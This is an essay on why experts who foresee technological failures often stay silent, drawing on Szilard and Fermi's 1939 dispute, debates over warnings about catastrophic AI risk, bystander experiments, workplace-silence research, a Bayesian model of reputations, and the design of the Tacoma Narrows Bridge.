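# Why well-informed experts who foresee technological failures often stay silent

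## What it means for an expert to stay silent

Engineers and scientists who foresaw a technological danger have sometimes kept it to themselves, told only a few colleagues, or described it as milder than they believed it was. Two reasons recur in accounts of such cases: the experts' peers did not yet share their view, and the experts did not want to look alarmist. Competing explanations are contracts, rank, secrecy, optimism, and doubt about whether the danger was real. Interest in the question has grown with artificial intelligence (AI), because some of the people who build it think advanced systems could kill very large numbers of people or cause human extinction, a possibility known as catastrophic AI risk.

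### Szilard and Fermi, 1939

In early January 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard visited his colleague Eugene Wigner in Princeton and learned that uranium atoms break in two when they absorb a neutron. Szilard reasoned that the fragments must give off neutrons. If enough came out each time, they would split further atoms in a self-sustaining chain reaction, and he saw at once that this might lead to a bomb. War was close, so he wanted physicists outside Germany to keep quiet about it. Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University, had thought of the same possibility independently and had already talked about it at a private meeting in Washington. Szilard asked Fermi's Columbia colleague Isidor Rabi to tell him that it ought to stay secret.

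In his "Reminiscences" in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls that he and Rabi went to Fermi's office to ask why Fermi had answered "Nuts!" Fermi told them that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when Rabi asked what he meant by remote, he said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard writes that he and Fermi disagreed from that first day. Both wanted to be "conservative", but Fermi took this to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking every precaution.

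A physicist who writes up a measurement should claim no more than the data support. Applying the same caution to the threat of a German bomb causes trouble, because a physicist who may have to live with that bomb has good reason to plan for the worse case.

Fermi said the odds were low and wanted to publish, so this is not a case of an expert staying silent. Szilard wanted silence, at least towards the outside world. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, proposing that nobody publish if the neutrons were found. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn looked for them at Columbia and found them in one afternoon. Fermi at first agreed to hold the results back, since this was a democracy and the majority wanted it. Then Joliot's group published its own finding in *Nature*, and Fermi saw no further point in waiting. Rabi told Szilard that he was now the only one at Columbia who wanted secrecy,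 that this would make his position difficult and eventually impossible, and that he should give in. The head of the department decided to publish.

### The claim and its examples

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist", the twelfth chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that history has many examples of "catastrophic risk being minimized and ignored" (quoted on Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site). Yudkowsky said in an interview that humans have "a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist" (Albergotti, 2025, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*). In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a supplement on the book's website, he and Soares recall that anyone who talked seriously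 about extinction by AI in 2015 got the kind of puzzled look "that many humans fear worse than death". Taken together, their claim is that people who see a catastrophe coming hold back because few others believe in it yet and because speaking up makes them look odd.

The historical examples illustrate disbelief and self-deception rather than silence. The chapter uses Chernobyl and the Titanic to show that people have trouble believing in an unthinkable disaster even once it has begun. Its parable concerns Thomas Midgley, the engineer behind leaded petrol, who insisted that the lead was safe and poisoned himself with it. The supplement adds Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and a smoker, whose arguments helped others to cast doubt on the link between cigarettes and lung cancer. The chapter and supplement present both men as having deluded themselves, so neither had a warning to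 withhold.

Much the same is true of the causes that Yudkowsky and Soares blame. Ethics Unwrapped highlights two of them, incentives and optimism. On incentives, Yudkowsky and Soares cite Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. This explains how a person fails to see a danger, but not why someone who does see it says nothing. The difference matters in practice because someone who doesn't believe in the danger needs better evidence, while someone who believes in it and keeps quiet may need a lawyer, an ally, or a boss who asks.

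The Szilard story only partly supports the point Yudkowsky and Soares use it to make. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, another page of the supplement, they fairly conclude that a renowned expert's first intuition can be a poor guide to drastic change. They also write that Fermi lost the argument over publishing. Fermi may have come to agree with Szilard later, but in Szilard's own account of the spring of 1939, Szilard lost, and both Columbia papers appeared in the *Physical Review* that April.

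They also suspect that executives in 2015 could win attention, and tens of millions of dollars, by calling AI a world-ending issue. They remember the puzzled looks going to people who said it, meant it and called it unacceptable. If so, people risked more by acting as though the alarming words were true than by saying them. This rests on their own experience and guesswork, but it suggests that "fear of sounding alarmist" needs a more precise definition before anyone tests it. Attitudes have also changed since then. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation post led millions of people to discover that leading AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, or more.

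### From suspicion to public warning

An expert who ends up warning the public usually passes through several steps. She suspects that something is wrong, and then a test or calculation makes her confident. She tells colleagues, then the person who can stop or change the technology, and finally outsiders. The order can vary. For example, Szilard told Rabi and Fermi about the danger weeks before he had a measurement.

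An expert stays silent when they believe a warning but don't give it to people who could act on it. An expert who never noticed the danger is ignorant of it, which is a different failing. An internal warning stays inside the expert's own organisation or profession. A public warning goes to the people at risk, the press, a legislature or an outside regulator. A softened warning understates what the expert believes.

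The process can stop at any of these steps, including the first. To run his experiment, Szilard needed a gram of radium, which he could not afford. His wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was that it would work, which was what the experiment was meant to find out. He borrowed $2,000 from a less wealthy friend. Columbia let him use its laboratory for only three months, and he later wondered whether the idea had seemed "a little too fantastic to be entirely respectable". A less stubborn man might have given up at that point with only a suspicion. Whether that would count as silence is debatable, since he would never have been sure enough to have much of a warning to give.

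An expert can also reach the person who decides and achieve nothing. Accounts that treat every disaster as a failure to speak overlook such people. Soon after the March experiment, Wigner insisted that the group inform the government, and Fermi went to Washington to brief a Navy committee. He explained the matter "in his cautious way", as Szilard puts it, and nothing came of it. Szilard heard only that a Navy adviser had telephoned another physicist to ask whether Fermi was a Fascist. In July Szilard asked the same adviser for money to speed up the experiments and learned that the Navy had almost no way to provide it. He then drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed on 2 August. It reached the President in October, through an economist who knew how to get it to him, and Roosevelt appointed a committee. Some nine months had passed between Wigner's news and a government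 response, and for most of that time the obstacle was the audience. In engineering, Roger Boisjoly of Morton Thiokol raised the fault in the space shuttle's O-ring seals as early as six months before the loss of Challenger, and for most of that time, according to the forum essay *Could you have stopped Chernobyl?*, his warning went unheeded.

Softened warnings are harder to spot than silence, because the expert did say something. Soares gives an example in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds about AI. The boldest warning anyone gave was that future systems might perhaps help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that they had a much bigger worry, that superintelligence might wipe out humanity and that the process could start in as little as three years. Soares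 was campaigning for bluntness at the time, and the example depends on his judgment that the guests believed more than they said.

### Reasons for holding back

If Soares read the table correctly, his dinner also illustrates pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that the others do not. People look round, see calm faces and stay calm themselves, as subjects did in a well-known experiment in which smoke seeped into a waiting room. This is one way that the first proposed reason, that peers have not yet reached the same view, might keep experts silent. There are at least two others: an expert may take her colleagues' disagreement as evidence that she is mistaken, which is often sensible, or she may be quite sure she is right but unwilling to face the consequences of standing alone. Rabi's advice to Szilard was about those consequences,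 although the unpopular position in that case was a wish for secrecy.

The second reason is the fear of being seen as an alarmist. *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* quotes Szilard's remark that what most scientists really fear is making fools of themselves. He admired Einstein for being free of this fear and willing to sound the alarm over uranium even though it might have proved a false alarm. The climate scientist James Hansen uses a narrower term, "scientific reticence", for scientists' reluctance to state alarming conclusions before the evidence is complete. Such reticence can come from fear or from ordinary scientific standards, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

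Then there are the rivals:

- **Contract or liability.** A non-disparagement agreement forbids a person to criticise a present or former employer. Even without one, a company may fear that a written admission of danger will turn up in court.
- **Rank.** The person who sees the fault may answer to the person who wants to go ahead. The essay on Chernobyl calls it "hopelessly akratic", meaning contrary to one's own judgment, to think something seriously wrong and obey anyway. That is a harsh verdict on people whose job was to obey.
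- **Secrecy.** Szilard kept quiet in public because he feared what Germany would do with the information, while he pressed his own government to act.
- **Optimism.** People expect the best of their own projects, and they get used to faults. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's term normalization of deviance describes the gradual acceptance of a known fault because it has not yet caused a disaster.
- **Honest doubt.** The expert thinks that the danger is small, or is not sure that it exists.

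Honest doubt is the hardest of these to explain by fear, because an expert who doubts a danger and says little about it has withheld nothing. In AI, experts often express this doubt openly. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award for the research behind current AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* that Hinton and Bengio are outspoken about the danger, while LeCun is outspokenly dismissive of it. They take the split as a sign of an immature field. LeCun's opinions are also enough to explain why he has not warned of the danger.

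Doubt can also be useful. In the months after the neutron experiment, Szilard and Fermi came to believe that a mixture of uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction. George Placzek, a physicist at Cornell, told them why it would not. Szilard immediately abandoned the idea and turned to graphite, which looked very promising by July. Szilard was right about the danger, but a critic could have dismissed it by pointing to his temporary mistake about the mechanism.

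### What a case has to show

A case counts as evidence that experts stay silent for a given reason only if a record from the time shows what the expert believed, the expert had a real chance to speak, and there is some evidence of why he or she did not.

Evidence that an expert foresaw a failure has to date from the time, because memory is unreliable after an accident. Hindsight bias makes the outcome look more foreseeable than it was, and witnesses may also want to believe they knew. Szilard's case easily meets this standard. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction, because he couldn't make it work. On 26 January 1939, after learning of fission, he cancelled the withdrawal by telegram. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a history from the US Department of Energy, quotes him writing immediately after he heard of the discovery that it might lead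 to energy on a large scale and "unfortunately also perhaps to atomic bombs". Fermi's 10 per cent estimate has weaker support. It comes from Szilard, who was the other party to the quarrel and who, according to the editors' note to his text, recorded the story on tape long afterwards.

Even a good record may capture only what someone said. Yudkowsky and Soares note in their supplement that what people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they actually expect to happen can differ. An engineer's private memo is better evidence of belief than a press interview, and a decision that required the engineer to give something up is better evidence than either.

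An expert has a real chance to speak when they can reach someone able to act, in time, and without sacrificing more than a person reasonably might. Fermi had such a chance before the Navy committee, and he took it. The last requirement, evidence of motive, is the hardest to meet. A written refusal, a colleague's note of a conversation, or a draft with the strong sentence crossed out would be enough. The expert's own later explanation is weaker evidence, because fear of seeming alarmist is a more flattering motive to admit than wanting to keep a job.

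These requirements exclude experts who saw a danger, told nobody and wrote nothing down, because they do not appear in any archive. The documented cases therefore lean towards experts who said at least something to somebody. They also lean towards disasters, since few people go back to collect doubts that proved unfounded. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, made a related complaint about the book's list of ignored risks, arguing that history is also full of predicted catastrophes that never came, from Malthus's population collapse to the Y2K computer bug.

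## Experiments and a simple model of holding back

Experimenters can count the silent people who are missing from archives, because they create the danger and watch how everyone reacts. They can also change one circumstance at a time to find out what held people back. However, the participants are mostly students, and the danger lasts a few minutes.

### The smoke-filled room

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, the social psychologists Latané and Darley (1968) invited male students at Columbia University to an interview about life at an urban university. While each student filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room, the experimenters fed whitish smoke through a small vent in the wall and watched him through one-way glass. He could leave and report the smoke at any time. The experimenters ended the session if he had not reported it within six minutes of noticing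 it, by which time the smoke was thick enough to blur the room.

Of the students who sat alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke. Others sat with two actors who noticed the smoke, showed no concern and went on writing, and only 10 per cent of these students reported it. The experimenters also ran eight groups of three ordinary students, none of whom knew what was going on. Somebody reported the smoke in three of the eight. (Later papers sometimes give the resulting 38 per cent as a share of the participants, but it is a share of the groups.)

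A group of three should report smoke more often than a student alone, since only one member has to act. Students on their own reported it 75 per cent of the time. If each member of a trio had been as likely to act, 98 per cent of the groups would have reported it, but only three in eight did. For that to happen, each member's chance of acting must have fallen to about 15 per cent, which is close to the figure for students who sat with actors paid to ignore the smoke. Real students who were trying to look composed therefore had nearly the same effect on each other as the actors did.

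Latané and Darley thought that the presence of others changed what people believed. Smoke from a vent is ambiguous, so each student looks at the others, sees them sitting calmly and concludes that it is probably harmless. Students who had stayed in their seats did tend to say afterwards that they had taken it for something other than smoke. On this account, most of them no longer believed there was a danger to warn anyone about. Another explanation is that they still suspected a fire but were embarrassed to look frightened. Both explanations would lead to the same number of students reporting the smoke. They can also work together, since students can mistake their neighbours for calm only if those neighbours are hiding their unease.

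A later experiment helps somewhat to tell them apart. In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, Kinateder and Warren (2016) told 150 volunteers at Brown University that the study was about visual attention and head movement. Ten minutes into a dull picture-matching task, a fire alarm with a siren and flashing lights went off above the door. A third of the volunteers were alone, a third stood beside an actor who glanced at the alarm and carried on, and a third stood beside an actor who looked at it and walked out. Half of the volunteers did this in a real laboratory, and half wore a headset and did it in a virtual copy.

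Of the 50 people in each condition, 26 left when alone, 9 left beside the passive actor and 38 left when the actor did. The passive actor had a stronger effect in the real room, where the published odds ratios imply that 17 of 25 people left when alone, 3 of 25 beside the passive actor and 23 of 25 beside the actor who left. The 1968 result therefore held with a different signal and one companion instead of two, and a single person who acts also makes others more likely to act.

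Kinateder and Warren also asked the volunteers afterwards how much risk they had felt, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings did not differ reliably between the three conditions and did not help predict who had left. If a companion's calm had worked by persuading people that nothing was wrong, those beside the passive actor should have felt safer. The result is therefore weak evidence against Latané and Darley's explanation and in favour of embarrassment or plain imitation. It is weak because the volunteers gave their ratings once it was all over, the difference between conditions only narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and a fire alarm is less ambiguous than a puff of white vapour.

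### Whether anyone speaks at all

Psychologists have repeated this kind of study many times, usually with a person in need of help in place of the smoke. Latané and Steve Nida reviewed more than 50 such studies in 1981. *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers* (Stalder, 2008) reports that the great majority of these studies found people more likely to help when alone than in a group. The finding that people hold back when others are present is among the most secure in social psychology.

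A danger with many witnesses may still be reported, because the chance that at least one person acts is different from the chance that a given person does. Stalder separated the two when he reanalysed Latané and Nida's 1981 review, and found that the effect of having more bystanders depended on whether they could see each other. In some studies, bystanders knew that others were present but could neither see nor talk to them. After Stalder corrected a small arithmetic error in the review, the victim in these studies got help from a group an estimated 89 per cent of the time and from a lone bystander 82 per cent of the time, and larger groups did better than small ones. The group figure is an estimate because each "group" contained only one real participant, and Latané and Nida had calculated what a whole group of such people would do. Where bystanders could see each other, adding more of them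 made no difference to whether anyone helped, and a victim was still more likely to get help from a lone bystander than from a group. Evidence from outside the laboratory is more encouraging. In *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage from three countries and found that bystanders usually stepped in when a conflict broke out in public.

Stalder's result also helps explain why people hold back. Latané and Nida had listed three causes: fear of what others will think, the influence of other people's inaction, and diffusion of responsibility, the belief that somebody else will deal with it. A person who cannot see or hear the other witnesses can still assume that one of them will act, but he cannot copy their inaction and has less reason to fear their judgment. Groups did well in those conditions. Stalder infers that diffusion of responsibility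 is too weak by itself to stop a group from helping, which implies that people hold back mostly because they see others do nothing and worry about being judged.

If experts behave like bystanders, ten engineers who read the same test report in separate offices are more likely to produce an objector than ten who discuss it round a table, where each can see that the other nine aren't objecting. But experts may well behave differently from the students, who were strangers to each other, had no expertise in smoke, answered to nobody in the room and would never have to work with the witnesses again. Experts should be harder to talk out of what they know, though they also have far more to lose by looking foolish in front of colleagues than a student has in front of two strangers.

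### Yudkowsky's fire alarm and Grace's reply

In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky used the smoke experiment to explain why AI researchers were not acting on a danger that some of them could see. People hesitate when they see smoke coming from under a door but leave when a fire alarm sounds, even though most alarms are false and the smoke is stronger evidence of a fire. Yudkowsky concluded that people who see smoke hesitate because they worry about how they will look, and that they mistake this worry for doubt about the fire. The alarm removes the worry by creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it is acceptable to leave and knows that everyone else knows it.

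He then argued, partly from history, that nothing will ever do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely in 1939, three years before he ran the first reactor. If the people about to make a breakthrough can't see it coming, people who know less about the leading project have little hope of seeing it.

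Yudkowsky argued that milestones do not settle the matter either, because anyone can explain them away. When a computer does something that people thought would take general intelligence, critics can reply that the task must have been easier than it looked. Sometimes they are right, as they largely were about chess in 1997. Prominent researchers had said they would believe AGI was close when they could see how to build it with existing tools, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when a machine impressed them in conversation. Yudkowsky thought such signs would arrive at about the same time as AGI itself. Roughly as he predicted, chatbots have since impressed many people in conversation without producing agreement that AGI is near.

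Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment for people who think AGI has an even chance of arriving within some number of years but find this too uncertain to act on. They imagine that everybody else on Earth gives it the same even chance and agrees on what people should do in that case. If acting now feels quite different, uncertainty about the date was not what held them back. This is a good test for an expert who says that the evidence is not yet strong enough, but it can mislead. An expert who learned that every informed person shared her estimate would have a sound reason to trust it more, so some of the change in feeling may be an honest response to evidence.

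In a long reply, Katja Grace, who runs the forecasting project AI Impacts, provisionally accepts that shame about looking frightened makes people less cautious than they should be (Grace, 2021). She rejects the account of fire alarms, because people ignore those too. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with an alarm also ringing, the woman on her own jumps up to investigate, while people surrounded by actors stay in their seats. In another film, people who hear an alarm grow nervous and wait for somebody to tell them what to do. Grace collected a month's worth of posts from people ignoring alarms in an airport, a hospital and their own homes. She also discusses the 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Some accounts blame diners' unwillingness to leave before they had finished eating or paid, though Grace is unsure how well supported that is.

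Videos and social media posts are weak evidence of how often this happens, but better evidence supports the same conclusion. In Kinateder and Warren's real laboratory, eight of the 25 people who were alone when the alarm sounded stayed, as did 22 of the 25 who were with a passive companion. Leytem and Stark (2016), in *The Role of Social Influence on How Residence Hall Inhabitants Respond*, surveyed people living in student residences. A quarter said they had ignored alarms, and all the respondents thought they would probably check what others were doing before reacting to the next one.

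This is a problem for the idea of common knowledge. If alarms sometimes fail to make leaving respectable, and people know this, then nobody who hears one can be sure that everyone else now regards leaving as respectable. Grace suggests that an alarm may only give a cautious person an excuse that does not depend on their own judgment. She compares it to a hypochondriac's pulse oximeter, which carries some weight with other people because the hypochondriac didn't build it. An engineer who can point to a failed test, rather than just a bad feeling about a design, has the same kind of protection.

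Grace also has a different idea of how concern spreads. People act less on a risk when they know others are watching, so concern builds more slowly than it should, but it still builds. Evidence accumulates, a few people speak early despite the embarrassment, and the next person then finds it easier to agree with them. She points out that people could stop believing the world was flat without any single event that made the truth undeniable to everyone at once. An expert should therefore assume that the conversation around her is biased towards calm, correct for that bias, and look for ways to make speaking easier for others.

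Kinateder and Warren's experiment supports Grace, since one active bystander walking out was enough to get others to leave. But her evidence about ignored alarms suggests that human groups are even less responsive than Yudkowsky supposed, and she admits that the gradual spread of concern is not obviously enough. She and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how fast it happens. If embarrassment about a danger takes twenty years to fade and the danger arrives in ten, concern will have spread gradually but still too late.

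The online panic of September 2026 doesn't fit either account neatly. It was sudden, but individuals had been speaking up for years before it, and no new feat by a machine triggered it. It made the experts' opinions close to common knowledge, but people still disagreed as much as before about how near the danger was.

### Bad news at work

Experts who foresee a failure are usually employees, so research on what employees keep from each other is closer to their situation than the experiment with smoke in a waiting room. In *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970), Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the basic reluctance the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages". In their experiment, a student learned of a telephone message asking another student to ring home about some news, which was either good or bad. Students were more willing to say the news was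 good than to say it was bad. The messenger had not caused the bad news, had no boss in the room and could not lose a job over it. If people hesitate even then, an engineer who has to tell a manager that his project is dangerous will feel some reluctance even without worrying about rank or contracts.

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed employees about times when they had kept a concern from their superiors. A leading reason was fear of being labelled or viewed negatively. This supports the idea that reputation keeps people quiet, but the concerns were ordinary workplace matters, such as a colleague's poor performance, and few involved a risk to anyone's life. The labels people feared, such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", also differ from "alarmist", because they suggest disloyalty rather than poor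 judgment. An engineer might dread one kind of label and not care about the other. Finally, the answers are people's own explanations of their conduct, and they had some reason to flatter themselves, though less than a famous scientist looking back on a disaster.

Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan pooled earlier studies in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (2021) and found that how much employees withhold depends more on whether they feel safe, while how much they volunteer depends more on whether they think it will make a difference. An employee can do both, for example by raising three problems in a meeting and keeping back a fourth that is worse. Managers who stop punishing bad news may therefore still hear little of it if their engineers believe nobody will act on it. Most of this research relies on questionnaires, which can show that fear and silence go together but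 are poor at showing which comes first.

### Morris's honest adviser

The economist Stephen Morris showed how a person with no fear of embarrassment can still give misleading advice. His *Political Correctness* (2001) begins with a social scientist advising a policymaker on affirmative action. If she concludes that the policy does not work and tells him so, he may think she is racist and disregard her later advice. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is a mistake.

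In the model, the truth about some question is either 0 or 1. The adviser receives a private signal that is right more often than wrong, and sends the decision-maker a message. The decision-maker acts on the message, later discovers the truth, and then consults the same adviser on a further question. He does not know whether the adviser is honest and wants him to do whatever fits the truth, or is biased and wants to push him towards 1 regardless.

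To solve such a model, start with the last question. By then the adviser has no future reputation to protect, so an honest one reports what she has seen and a biased one says 1. How much the decision-maker believes a message of 1 depends on how honest he thinks the adviser is, so both kinds of adviser want to reach the last question with a reputation for honesty.

That affects what they say about the earlier question. Biased advisers say 1 more often than honest ones do, so anyone who says 1 loses some reputation. This happens even when the truth turns out to be 1, because a biased adviser would certainly have said 1, while an honest one might have received the wrong signal. An honest adviser whose signal is 1 has to weigh the good she can do by reporting it against the influence she will lose. If the later question is important enough, she says 0. The decision-maker can work this out, so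 he learns less from a 0 than he otherwise would. Morris proves that when the future matters enough compared with the present, the early advice conveys no information.

In the case of warnings, 1 means "take precautions" and the biased adviser is an alarmist. The honest expert in the model keeps quiet out of public spirit, because she wants people to listen to her on a more important occasion. Experts who talk about saving their credibility reason the same way, and they may be right to do so. They are wrong if the more important occasion never arrives, or if they put off speaking again when it does.

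### A worked example

A simpler example with several experts can show why they wait for each other, which Morris's model cannot do because it has a single adviser. Suppose that one expert in ten is an alarmist, who always warns. The others warn only when they see a sign of danger, which appears 5 per cent of the time and is visible to every expert. The public cannot see the sign and must judge the danger from the warnings alone.

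When one expert warns, Bayes' rule determines how far the public should revise its opinion of her. The chance that a given expert is an alarmist, and so warns, is 0.10. The chance that she is an ordinary expert who has seen the sign, and so warns, is 0.90 × 0.05, or 0.045. The total probability of a warning is therefore 0.145. Alarmists account for 0.10 ÷ 0.145, or 69 per cent, of that total, so her warning raises the chance that she is an alarmist from 10 per cent to 69 per cent.

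If a second expert also warns, the first is less likely to be an alarmist. When the sign has appeared, which has a probability of 0.05, both experts warn whatever their type. When it has not, both warn only if both are alarmists. The probability of no sign and two alarmists is 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.0095, so the total probability of two warnings is 0.0595. The first expert is an alarmist in a tenth of the cases with a sign (0.005) and in all of the cases without one (0.0095), a total of 0.0145. Dividing 0.0145 by 0.0595 gives a 24 per cent chance that the first expert is an alarmist. With a third warning, the same calculation gives 12 per cent.

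| Experts who have warned | Chance that a given one of them is an alarmist | Chance that the sign has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 69% | 34% |
| Two | 24% | 84% |
| Three | 12% | 98% |

The right-hand column shows the warning's effect from the public's point of view. A single warning raises the chance of real danger from 5 to 34 per cent, which is ample reason to investigate if the danger is serious. The public is right to take the danger more seriously and to think that the expert who gave the warning is probably an alarmist. Her warning therefore helps the public but damages her reputation.

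Suppose now that two ordinary experts have both seen the sign. To get the warning out, each would accept others thinking there was a one-in-four chance that he or she was an alarmist, but not a two-in-three chance. Each would gladly speak second but won't speak first, so neither speaks, although each knows that the danger is real and that the other has seen the sign.

The 69 per cent figure understates the risk of going first, because it applies only while the public has yet to hear from anyone else. If the other expert has had every chance to speak and stays silent, a public that expects honest experts to warn whenever they see the sign will conclude that there was no sign and that the one who spoke is certainly an alarmist. It will also conclude that the silent expert is sound, since an alarmist would have spoken.

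Reluctance to speak also reinforces itself. If ordinary experts who see the sign speak up only half the time, the probability that a single warning came from an alarmist rises from 69 to 82 per cent. If they never speak first, only alarmists do, and the public is right to think so. A profession can get stuck in this state even if nobody in it is dishonest or mistaken about the danger.

The students in the smoke may have misread each other's calm, but nobody in the example misreads a colleague. Surveys that compare AI researchers' own views with what they think their colleagues believe can detect that sort of misreading, but not the problem in the example, where two experts could agree completely and each still prefer that the other write the letter. Signing it together helps, because the public then hears two warnings at once and neither of them has to pass through the 69 per cent.

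The figures depend heavily on the starting assumptions. If only one expert in a hundred is an alarmist, an expert who warns alone has a 17 per cent chance of being one, so she has little to fear. If we instead change how often the sign appears, the chance is 18 per cent when it appears half the time and 92 per cent when it appears only 1 per cent of the time. The penalty for going first is therefore heaviest for rare dangers, which the public is least likely to hear about from anybody else.

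The example also treats the experts as independent. If the two who warn belong to the same circle, so that either both are alarmists or neither is, the second warning adds no information and the figure stays at 69 per cent. The public may therefore be less persuaded by a warning signed by a dozen experts from one school of thought than by one signed by two experts who normally disagree.

A more serious omission is doubt, because every expert in the example sees the sign and reads it correctly. Real signs are ambiguous, and two competent engineers can disagree about the same crack. An expert whose colleagues say nothing therefore has reason to wonder whether she is mistaken, and waiting to hear what they think may be good practice. An outside observer can't tell from her delay whether she is unsure or protecting her reputation.

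The example also leaves out the outcome. If the sign later becomes public, the first expert's standing returns to its original 10 per cent, since everybody would have warned in that case. An expert whose warning people heed in time cannot be vindicated this way, because the bridge stays up and nobody can be sure that it would have fallen. The example also ignores that repeated false alarms can wear out an audience, and that silence can do harm, which an expert may feel keenly if she lives downstream of a dam that might fail.

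Finally, the public in the example can only count warnings, whereas real audiences can also ask for reasons. An expert who shares a calculation that others can check no longer relies on her reputation alone, and an alarmist will find it harder to produce one that passes such a check. This protects the expert most when some of the audience can follow the calculation and she is free to show it to them.

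## Tacoma Narrows Bridge: doubts set aside for a leading designer

The engineers who disliked the design of the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, were easier to dismiss because they had no calculation to support their doubts. In 1938, nobody knew how to calculate what the wind would do to the bridge. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff of New York, was the leading authority on the theory behind modern suspension bridges. The bridge opened on 1 July 1940 and fell into Puget Sound on 7 November.

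### Two designs

The roadway of a suspension bridge hangs from cables, and designers usually stiffen it with trusses, which are deep, open steel frameworks along each side. Clark Eldridge, an engineer in the state highway department, planned a bridge with trusses 25 feet deep and estimated its cost at $11 million. In May 1938 the state applied for federal money, seeking a grant from the Public Works Administration (PWA) and a loan from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation. The PWA thought the plan too expensive. Moisseiff said he could cut the cost to $7 million, according to *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, an account by the state's transport department. He replaced the trusses with solid steel girders only 8 feet deep and lengthened the main span.

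Accounts differ on how Moisseiff got the job. Eldridge wrote in his autobiography that Moisseiff and the foundation consultants had offered the PWA a cheaper bridge, and that the PWA then suggested them to the state. The PWA's acting commissioner denied that it had nominated or preferred anyone. The bridge engineer Frank Griggs thinks Eldridge was probably closer to the truth (*Galloping Gertie, Part 1*, STRUCTURE, 2022). If so, the state engineers never had a free choice between two designs, because the funding was tied to Moisseiff's.

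| Bridge | Main span | Depth of truss or girder | Width | Depth to span | Width to span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate (1937) | 4,200 ft | 25 ft | 90 ft | 1:168 | 1:47 |
| Bronx-Whitestone (1939) | 2,300 ft | 11 ft | 74 ft | 1:209 | 1:31 |
| Eldridge's plan for Tacoma | 2,600 ft | 25 ft | 39 ft | 1:104 | 1:67 |
| Moisseiff's bridge (1940) | 2,800 ft | 8 ft | 39 ft | 1:350 | 1:72 |

According to the National Park Service's *National Register of Historic Places Registration Form* for the ruins, engineers had once recommended a truss at least a fortieth as deep, and a roadway at least a thirtieth as wide, as the span was long. Both Tacoma designs broke both rules, as the Golden Gate had. They were about equally narrow, because forecast traffic did not justify more than two lanes, and differed mainly in depth. In proportion to its span, Moisseiff's girder was less than half as deep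 as the Golden Gate's truss. The Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in New York, on which he was a consultant, was closer to his Tacoma design in relative depth, but in 1938 it was still under construction and nobody had seen how it behaved.

Moisseiff relied on deflection theory, which the Austrian engineer Josef Melan had developed. Moisseiff had first applied it to a large American suspension bridge in 1909. A cable that already carries a heavy load is hard to pull out of shape, so a long, heavy bridge gets much of its stiffness from its own weight and needs a smaller truss. The theory saved hundreds of tons of steel on a single bridge. Engineers who used it treated wind as a steady sideways push, usually of 30 pounds per square foot. Moisseiff's bridge met that standard, and on paper it could withstand a wind of 120 miles per hour.

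These calculations left out the wind's ability to move a deck up and down or twist it. Under a steady push, a deck bends until the steel resists with equal force, and then it stops. But air flowing past a flat-sided girder breaks into eddies, which push the deck first one way and then the other. If the pushes come at the deck's natural frequency, each one adds to the motion. Once the deck starts to twist, the twisting shapes the eddies, and the wind adds energy to the motion until something breaks. Engineers still argue about the details at Tacoma, but a bridge strong enough for any steady wind can have little resistance to these motions.

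Wind destroyed or damaged ten suspension bridges between 1818 and 1889, but by the 1930s the leading designers blamed those failures on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. Four months after the Tacoma collapse, Columbia University professor J. K. Finch reviewed the old cases and concluded that the problem was not new and had "simply been forgotten" (quoted by WSDOT).

### The reviews of 1938

According to WSDOT, when Moisseiff's drawings reached the highway department, its engineers protested that the plan was "fundamentally unsound" and had sacrificed weight and width to save money. WSDOT also says Charles Andrew, the toll bridge authority's chief consulting engineer, fought the cost-cutting. It gives no date or document for the engineers' protest and quotes nothing Andrew wrote at the time.

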